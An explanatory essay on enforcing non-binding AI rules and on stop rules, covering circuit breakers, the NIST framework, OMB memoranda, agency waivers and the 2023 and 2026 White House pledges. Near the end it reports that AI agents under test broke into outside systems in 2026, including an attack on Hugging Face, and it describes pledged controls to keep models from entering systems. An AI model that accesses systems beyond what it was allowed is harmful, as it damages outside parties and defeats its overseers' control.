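# How non-binding AI rules are enforced, and whether they can halt a deployment

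## Soft law, binding rules and stop rules

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits through which governments, companies and other bodies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of it is ordinary law, but far more consists of principles, guidance, technical standards, codes of practice and pledges that no court can enforce directly. Ministries, international organisations, professional societies and AI companies have written large numbers of these since the mid-2010s. Among the most closely watched are the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. In these frameworks, developers explain how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them.

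Any such text raises the practical questions of what happens to someone who ignores it and whether it provides for keeping an AI system out of use, or withdrawing it, once the danger passes a stated limit. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. For example, a regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule that never requires a halt. A company can also promise to halt a deployment when no one else has the power to make it do so.

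### Obligation, precision and delegation

Non-binding texts are usually called soft law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined soft law in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Most writers on AI now repeat his definition. A binding rule is a duty that a court, regulator or superior authority can enforce against the party it addresses.

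Soft law and binding rules differ by degree, and the standard framework for describing the difference comes from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the legal character of an arrangement into three dimensions. Obligation means that the rule legally binds the party, so its behaviour is subject to scrutiny under the wider legal system. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

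Each dimension varies by degree and can change independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues count law as hard when all three dimensions are high, or at least obligation and delegation. A legal system can do without precision at the start because courts will fill in a vague rule case by case, as American courts did with the ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Without a court, the people whose conduct the rule governs end up interpreting it themselves. Abbott and colleagues make this point about states, but it applies with little adjustment to a company that decides for itself whether its own model has become too dangerous.

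Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* discusses two AI texts that each score high on some dimensions and low on others. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, so it scores high on obligation for states that ratify it. But its duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law are general, states have wide room to choose their own measures, and it has no court of its own. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for the procedures organisations use to manage AI, is close to the reverse. Adoption is voluntary, but it sets out technical and organisational measures in enough detail for an outside auditor to check them. The standard may well affect a company seeking certification more than the treaty does.

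A rule can also be precise without being strict. Abbott and colleagues note in a footnote that telling drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour to "drive slowly" may slow them down, while a limit of 55 changes nothing. Likewise, an exact limit in an AI policy constrains nobody if it is set far above anything likely to happen.

### How a text that does not bind can still cost something

Abbott and his co-authors left coercion out of their definition of law because hardly any international institution could meet that requirement. A definition for AI has to include it, because the practical issue is whether anyone can make a company do what it said. From here on, a promise is enforceable if someone other than the promiser can compel performance or penalize failure. A regulator or a customer with a contract meets that test, but a review board that the company appoints and can dissolve does not.

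Soft law can meet the test too, by borrowing. Indirect enforcement is any route by which a soft-law text gains consequences through something else that binds or bites. The main routes are these:

- A statute can refer to the text, either by making it compulsory or by offering a safe harbour, which is a legal defence or a presumption of compliance for those who follow it.
- A buyer, and above all a government buyer, can write the text into a contract or make it a condition of bidding.
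- A certifier can audit an organisation against the text and refuse or withdraw the certificate.
- A court in a negligence case can treat the text as evidence of the standard of care, meaning the caution that a reasonable company would have shown.
- A consumer-protection agency can act against a company for deception if it publicly commits to a code and then does not live up to it.
- Customers, staff, investors and the press can make a broken promise expensive through the loss of reputation.

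Most of this list is already in Marchant, and The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) expands on the purchasing route. The World Bank is a clear, older example of the contract route. It writes its policies on environmental impact and indigenous peoples into loan agreements, which makes them legally binding on the borrower.

Other gatekeepers can play a similar role. Marchant's favourite example is stem cell research, where the top journals publish only authors who can show that they followed the field's agreed standards (*Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Carnegie Council, 2021). Insurers are a more doubtful candidate. In *AI Insurance* (2021), Tournas and Bowman expect insurers to act as early "quasi-regulators" of AI, as they did with nanotechnology, by setting premiums and refusing cover. But their evidence is thin. The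 large insurers published reports on nanotechnology, and in 2010 one American firm launched a special policy for manufacturers of nanomaterials, which it no longer seems to offer. This evidence shows that insurers paid attention to nanotechnology, but not that any manufacturer changed what it did.

Soft law can also harden, when a legislature turns it into a binding rule. Pasqua's example is the EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding regulation with requirements that go back to the ethics guidelines of a 2019 expert group. Marchant saw an early sign of hardening in a 2018 California resolution "expressing support" for the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 that participants at a 2017 conference of AI researchers and other experts had agreed on. That resolution gave nobody any new power, so it did not harden the principles under the definition above.

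A buyer can withhold a contract, or an auditor a certificate, at the start, but most other indirect ways of enforcing non-binding rules take effect after a promise has been broken. They can lead to financial loss or a damaged reputation, but they seldom stop a deployment.

### The count of 634 programmes

The best figures on how much AI soft law has any of these mechanisms come from Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who spent about a year and a half building a database of AI soft law with ASU Law. They used a scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field. According to *Soft law 2.0*, they included a programme if it fitted the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI methods or applications, and appeared by the end of 2019. The team described each programme with 14 variables and labelled its text with 15 themes and 78 sub-themes.

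They found 634 programmes from 64 countries and regions, only 20 of which dated from before 2015. More than half came from the United States, Europe or international organisations. Governments created more than a third of the total, even though they can make binding law. There were 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 statements of principle, together 79% of the total, along with 60 standards and 16 certification or voluntary programmes. Only 12, or just under 2%, were voluntary moratoria or bans, the one category meant to stop an activity.

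Gutierrez and Marchant reported in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Describing the same finding later for the Carnegie Council, Marchant said that about two-thirds offered no public mechanism for ensuring they would deliver what they promised.

For enforcement by outsiders, the real picture is probably worse than that, because the coding counted staff training, a dedicated budget and the commitment of senior executives as mechanisms. These may help, but whoever made the promise controls all of them. Only a few of the coded types, such as third-party verification and external committees, involve anyone else. On the other hand, some programmes may have had internal procedures that they never disclosed, though outsiders can hardly invoke a procedure they don't know about. The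 count also stops at the end of 2019, before any frontier developer had published a safety framework, so it covers the practices those frameworks grew out of and cannot be used to judge how good the frameworks are.

Marchant knows all this but still defends soft law because of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to develop faster than legislatures can regulate it. Any organisation can write or amend a code without formal rulemaking, several groups can try different approaches at once, and a code can apply across borders because it isn't tied to a single jurisdiction. Statutes can take a very long time. Around 2006, Marchant took part in discussions where some people insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

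This is a good argument for having soft law while better rules are on the way, but a weaker one for relying on it. Marchant concedes that the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" do not, and that a code can serve as whitewash. In 2021 he raised a more serious difficulty, which is that voluntary guidelines work best when each company gains from following them, for instance because its products then work with everyone else's, whereas AI needs guidelines that hurt profits. The incentive to comply must be close to its weakest when a company has promised to halt a deployment, because it loses revenue at once while its competitors carry on.

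### The parts of a stop rule

A stop rule is a rule, fixed in advance, that names a condition and requires deployment, use or development to halt when the condition arises. A complete one has five parts:

1. a quantity that someone measures;
2. a limit on that quantity;
3. a required action, specific enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened (stopping new sales, stopping training and switching off existing customers are very different things);
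4. a person or body with the authority to carry the halt out;
5. the conditions for starting again.

Without the fifth part, a halt lasts either until somebody loses patience or forever, and people who fear that it will last forever will be slow to admit that the limit has been crossed.

An automatic halt takes effect when a set condition is met, without anyone having to decide. A discretionary halt happens only if a named person or body decides on it. Lawmakers have long faced the same choice. A speed limit defines what is unacceptable in advance, while a ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide afterwards on the facts. An automatic halt doesn't allow for the particular case, but it prevents people from reopening the argument about the limit when stopping is most expensive.

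Even a rule that looks firm can include a means of avoiding it. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The equivalent in AI rules is a waiver, a recorded permission to continue without meeting a requirement. Who may grant a waiver, and whether outsiders learn of it, can matter as much as the requirement itself.

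Not all limits in AI policy are stop rules. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, above which the risk counts as unacceptable. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A developer that crosses a compute threshold generally has to report more, test more or guard the model better, but can then continue.

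An off switch gives someone the means to halt a system but doesn't specify when to use it. A recall takes a product back after someone has found a fault in it, so people decide on each recall separately, after they have the evidence. A moratorium halts activity, but typically from a set date rather than in response to a measurement.

### Circuit breakers on the stock market

The United States has had a numerical, automatic stop rule for stock trading since 1988, when exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. These suspend trading in all shares when prices fall too far in a single day. They are now triggered when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, an official explainer for investors, a fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, but only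 if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. After the 15 minutes, the exchanges reopen through auctions under their existing rules.

The exchanges write these rules and the SEC approves them under a federal statute, so they are binding, precise and backed by an agency. In a filing that the SEC (2021) published, the New York Stock Exchange called the breakers an "important, automatic mechanism", though people still take part. Falls of 7% halted the market on four days in March 2020, and each time the exchange had opened a conference call with other exchanges and the regulators before the limit was reached. The people on the call were there to carry out the halt, which the rules already required.

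The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the breakers permanent, reports that the mechanics worked well. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, as did the great majority of some 900,000 options series. About 5,000 options trades went through anyway and were voided. Every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

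Choosing the numbers took much longer. Under the 1988 rules, a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index halted trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 halted it for two. The exchanges had raised the lower limit to 350 points by the time a circuit breaker first tripped, in October 1997, but the market had grown so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. Trading paused for half an hour, and after it resumed the market fell to the next limit. The exchanges then changed to percentages, starting at 10%. In May 2010 the market plunged 9% and rebounded without tripping a breaker. The present limits date from 2012.

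The S&P 500 lost 4.36% on 5 November 2026, wiping out nearly $3 trillion (Stevenson, 2026, *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes*). That is almost the same percentage as the fall that stopped trading in 1997, and well short of today's 7% threshold. South Korea's thresholds are falls of 8%, 15% and 20%, and the main index must stay down by that much for more than a minute before trading halts. This happened on 28 July 2026, and trading stopped for 20 minutes, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

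It is less certain that circuit breakers calm the market than that they halt trading. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts of March 2020 had a calming effect. The SEC found the evidence for this inconclusive and said only that the halts did not appear to have done harm. It approved the circuit-breaker rule on the condition that exchanges test the system regularly and report on any halt within six months.

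A stop rule like this is easy to apply in markets. The index is a public number, updated continuously, that everyone accepts. A halt lasts minutes and applies to all traders at once, so nobody falls behind a rival by obeying. AI has no agreed index of danger, and a developer that halts alone may lose months to its rivals.

Still, the circuit breaker gives a standard to measure other rules against. One can put the same five questions to any AI rule, from a government playbook to a driverless car permit, and for the circuit breaker each has a short answer:

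1. Who, other than the party that made the promise, can enforce it? (The SEC, which stands over the exchanges.)
2. By what route? (Exchange rules that bind under a federal statute.)
3. With what sanction? (Late trades can be void, and the SEC can discipline an exchange that breaks its own rules.)
4. On what trigger? (A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in one index in one day.)
5. If there is a halt, is it numerical and automatic, or does it wait for somebody to decide? (It is both numerical and automatic.)

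## Guidance from the US government: the NIST framework and the budget office's memoranda

Two US government offices have issued guidance on when an AI system should be taken out of use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, writes for anyone who builds or uses AI. It can't require them to follow its guidance, and it leaves them to set the limit beyond which they should stop using a system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, writes for those agencies, which must follow its instructions. It sets a deadline and requires agencies to stop using a system if a safeguard is missing, rather than when measured harm reaches a certain level.

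### The NIST framework and its blanks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each. Neither is mandatory. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the policy catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, classes the framework as non-binding and voluntary.

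NIST advises in the framework that where a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk well enough. Its examples are severe harm that is already happening, significant harm that is imminent, and catastrophic risk. This guidance is stronger than most soft law because it covers development as well as deployment. But whether it applies depends on what counts as "unacceptable", which NIST does not define. The framework explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear.

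There is more detail in NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on the fourth function. Under item 1.1, an organisation determines whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its "development or deployment should proceed". NIST suggests weighing the risks against the benefits, with test results in hand, and documenting the trade-offs. Item 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use. That may be necessary, according to NIST, when:

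- the system has reached the end of its life;
- its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance;
- adequate fixes are beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the feasible fixes fall short of legal or other standards;
- monitoring has picked up a coming danger that nobody can fix in time.

An organisation that followed item 2.4 carefully would have nearly all of a stop rule. NIST recommends metrics and decision thresholds for deactivation, assigned roles, protocols for a safe shutdown, and criteria for redeployment, which are close to the five parts of a complete rule. But it leaves every value blank. One hospital could set its limit at one wrong diagnosis in a thousand and another at one in ten, and both would be following the Playbook. NIST also tells organisations to "re-calibrate" their risk tolerances in the light of monitoring. This makes sense when an organisation learns that its limit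 was too loose, but it also allows an organisation to raise the limit in the same week that its system reaches it.

It is reasonable for the NIST framework to leave the figures blank, because it has to cover both film recommenders and power grids, and no single figure would suit both. NIST refers users to the criteria of their sector or profession and suggests that they develop their own where none exist. Any existing numbers should therefore be in sector guidance.

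In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, the reporting of safety events, bias and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should keep checking how their AI tools perform, but it gives no error rate or number of incidents at which they must switch a tool off, even though hospitals already count errors.

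The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners to use when they evaluate a bank's AI. These examiners can press a bank about its answers, which NIST staff cannot do. The framework includes risk tiers, but the OCC labels both the tiers and the method for assigning them "illustrative".

Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that a company can comply fully with the NIST framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. Saparning proposes a digital certificate instead. Assessors would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions and refuse permission if any score fell below a set limit. But each jurisdiction would have to choose those limits, which the NIST framework does not set.

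The OECD's AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are even weaker than NIST's guidance. They call for mechanisms so that systems that risk causing undue harm can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed", but they include no rule for when to stop a system, whereas NIST at least advises people to stop.

A new version of the framework is on the way. NIST describes it as "in progress" and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which bears on the passages about halting. The 2023 framework remains on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last changed on 30 September 2026, alongside a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. The page's title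 matches an executive order of the day before, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

### How the voluntary texts gain force

Texas gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to incite self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can escape liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework. The statute refers to the profile's most recent version, so NIST can change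 what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature.

Colorado's safe harbour is less dependable. The state's 2024 AI Act offered a defence to companies that followed the NIST framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard or an equivalent, and that found and fixed the violation themselves. Legislators then moved the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, before anyone could use the defence, and its terms have stayed in dispute. The EU offers similar protection through the presumption of compliance attached to its code of practice. Newer state laws on frontier developers hold each company to its own safety framework.

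A safe harbour of this kind does little to stop a deployment. A company that ignores the NIST framework in Texas loses one possible defence, which matters only if it also breaks the act. Because the act's main prohibitions depend on intent, a careless company may never need that defence.

Contracts can bind a supplier more directly. In the autumn of 2026, the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, issued a long-awaited AI clause for its contracts as a "deviation" from the standing purchasing regulations. Some who had commented on earlier versions were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

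ISO/IEC 42001 gets its force from certification, but Saparning argues that a certificate shows that a company followed the right procedures, not that a particular system may run in a particular place. A company that loses its certificate may lose sales, but the loss doesn't stop its systems from running.

Lawyers are already preparing for negligence cases that cite NIST's guidance. In a client note, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring says that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is a prediction about a draft, and courts don't have to treat the profile as a benchmark.

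Courts have long treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. By the same reasoning, a company that follows NIST can still be negligent. The framework also makes a breach hard to prove, because it leaves companies to set their own limits. A plaintiff can't point to a figure that the defendant exceeded unless the defendant wrote one down. If a company sets a limit under item 2.4 and then exceeds it, that limit becomes strong evidence against the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague limits.

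Courts have hardly tested these routes to enforcement for AI. No court appears to have applied the Texas or Colorado defence yet, or to have decided a negligence claim by measuring an AI company against the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Contract is the surest route in principle, because courts routinely enforce written terms, but the new federal clause is only months old.

### A rule for the government's own agencies

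OMB first set out its rule in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum usually known as M-24-10. It required agencies to put minimum safeguards in place by 1 December 2024 for AI that affected people's safety or rights, "or else stop using" any AI that fell short. It only encouraged them to draw on the NIST framework for anything further.

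The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum's main theme is faster adoption, and it doesn't mention the NIST framework at all, but it kept the duty to stop. It covers nearly every executive agency. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the risk rules, and AI inside national security systems is outside the memorandum altogether. The rule works in this order:

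1. The agency decides whether a use is "high-impact". It is if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and pre-employment screening.
2. For each high-impact use, the agency carries out seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a route for affected people to get a human review or appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.
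3. The agency had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that it had done so.
4. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".
5. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific application, after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency normally has to publish a summary.

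Pilot programmes are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has certified them.

The 2024 version was stricter in at least one respect. If an agency wanted to take a use out of the presumed categories, its chief AI officer had to make the decision personally, based on a documented risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate agency official" can decide this by sending the chief AI officer written documentation, which OMB sees on request. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each such decision. But the 2024 version let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, and M-25-21 does not. It didn't need to, because it was issued four months after the original deadline and gave every agency a new one.

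This is a serious rule compared with NIST's advice. It has a date, a condition that an outsider could check from a complete record, a required action, and compliance as the condition for starting again. It is also binding in the sense used here, since OMB has authority over the agencies and can demand their records.

None of the seven practices sets a limit on harm, such as a maximum error rate or injury count. An impact assessment must describe the potential effects on privacy and civil rights, and an independent reviewer inside the agency must review it, but in the last step an official signs to accept the risk. An agency could therefore keep using a fraud detector that wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits, as long as its documents were in order, but would have to stop using a harmless one that had no testing record.

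OMB addresses harm more directly in the memorandum's opening pages. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not "performing at an appropriate level", and must stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". But the agency itself decides what level is appropriate and whether mitigation is possible, so any halt on these grounds is discretionary.

Nobody outside government can invoke the rule, because the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", as a footnote states. Someone who loses a benefit because of an untested system can't sue the agency for missing the April deadline, and would have to rely on another law, such as a privacy or civil rights statute. The memorandum also sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using such a system. OMB can review the agency and ask for its records, but officials of the same administration would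 have to settle any further action among themselves.

### What agencies did by April 2026

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the deadline. Its findings, published in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, show that the rule probably took some AI out of use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed its own. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements don't apply. The State Department's inventory listed one high-impact pilot as retired, although a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing.

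Only five uses can be counted, though Labor and NASA gave no totals. The deadline may not have been the reason for all of them, since agencies also drop projects for ordinary reasons.

Other agencies kept systems running without meeting every requirement. When the Environmental Protection Agency updated its inventory after the deadline, its one deployed high-impact use still didn't meet them all, and the agency said it was still "coordinating across internal offices". NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. There was no information about an appeal process for the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses. On a plain reading of the requirements, agencies had to stop any use that lacked a required practice and had no waiver. FedScoop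 reported no sanction against any of these agencies.

Five departments had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept that as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

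Reclassifying a use was easier than bringing it into compliance or shutting it down. The Environmental Protection Agency changed a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These particular changes may well be right, as office assistants and filing software don't sound like the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But agencies classify their own uses, and an agency that reclassifies a use this way no longer has to apply any of the seven practices to it.

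FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies across the US government disclosed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025. They labelled roughly 430 of these (12%) high-impact, compared with about 16% in the equivalent categories the year before. Another 110 fell into a category presumed to be high-impact, but the agencies concluded that they weren't. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the data, found that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called that definition "extremely narrow".

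Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the "principal basis" wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. AI in government usually informs a person who then decides, so it can be very hard to tell whether the AI was the principal basis for the decision. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the process. The problem isn't entirely new, since M-24-10 used the same test.

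The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, has since applied the test to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (August 2026), the office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the stricter category. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the guidance encourages agencies to rebut the presumption.

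### Waivers

Few agencies have needed a waiver, since they can relabel tools instead. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report on any waivers they grant, and FedScoop found that most inventories didn't mention them. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from document searches, and excused the laboratory from the independent review. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it seems to have waived a requirement that didn't apply. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expects waivers to become more common and considers them a useful sign of how well the rules are working.

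Homeland Security has since given itself a much broader power. Its revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the ban it keeps on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the same group said in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). He objected that the officer can grant a waiver without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without notice to Congress or the public, and that waivers have no expiry date.

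The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of the seven practices for a high-impact use. But the surveillance ban is in the department's own directive and is not one of those practices, so OMB's reporting duties don't clearly apply to a waiver of it. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the consistency requirement will restrain anyone, because a competent officer can always put together a justification.

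The question already arises at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is part of the department. In the month the directive took effect, the agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that would enable it to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour in advance. It told FedScoop that its own information office would assess whether any use of AI under the contract was consistent with the directive.

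## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The White House can order a federal agency to stop using an AI system, but it has no such general authority over the companies that build AI systems. Instead it has asked those companies for promises, including broad safety pledges in July 2023 under President Biden and in September 2026 under President Trump. Neither pledge carried a penalty, so they are a fairly good test of what a pledge can do on its own.

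### What companies promised in 2023

Seven companies signed the first pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with governments and with each other;
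- to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model;
- to offer bounties to outsiders who find flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images;
- to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they did in safety tests;
- to do research on risks to society;
- to put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

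The companies intended to keep these pledges until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The closest the pledges came to a rule for halting a deployment was a general duty to make sure products were safe before public release. To meet it, companies promised to test their models and report on the tests they used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy. But they didn't specify any test result that would prevent a model's release.

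### How well they kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the pledge into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and gave a company one point or none for each. To earn the point, a company needed its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis didn't count. Two team members scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team then settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording, which makes it hard to tell, for instance, what a company must do to meet a commitment to "protecting children".

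The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned all three available points. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

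A zero here means that the team found no adequate public evidence; the company may still have guarded its weights. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they did. They also have good reason not to describe their security in detail, because doing so would help attackers. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so companies could evidently publish some evidence.

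High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made content, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point on child safety for working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

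The scores can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies that want customers would do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. These results fit Marchant's observation that voluntary guidelines work best where companies gain from following them. A company that did badly had little to fear, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress.

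### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The 2026 pledge came after AI models under test broke into outside systems that summer. In one incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

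The signatories of the 2026 pledge were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. All of their companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledge. Microsoft and Amazon, which both scored well above average on the 2023 pledge, did not sign the 2026 one.

The text takes up a single page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

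1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work as intended and that problems get fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
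4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

The four commitments are a sensible way to organise oversight inside a company, but they set no level of capability or harm at which training or deployment must end. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as the company intends, and could therefore truthfully report that the monitoring works on a model that nobody should release. The duty to fix problems comes closest to requiring a halt, but a company can fix a problem with a software patch and doesn't have to hold the model back in the meantime.

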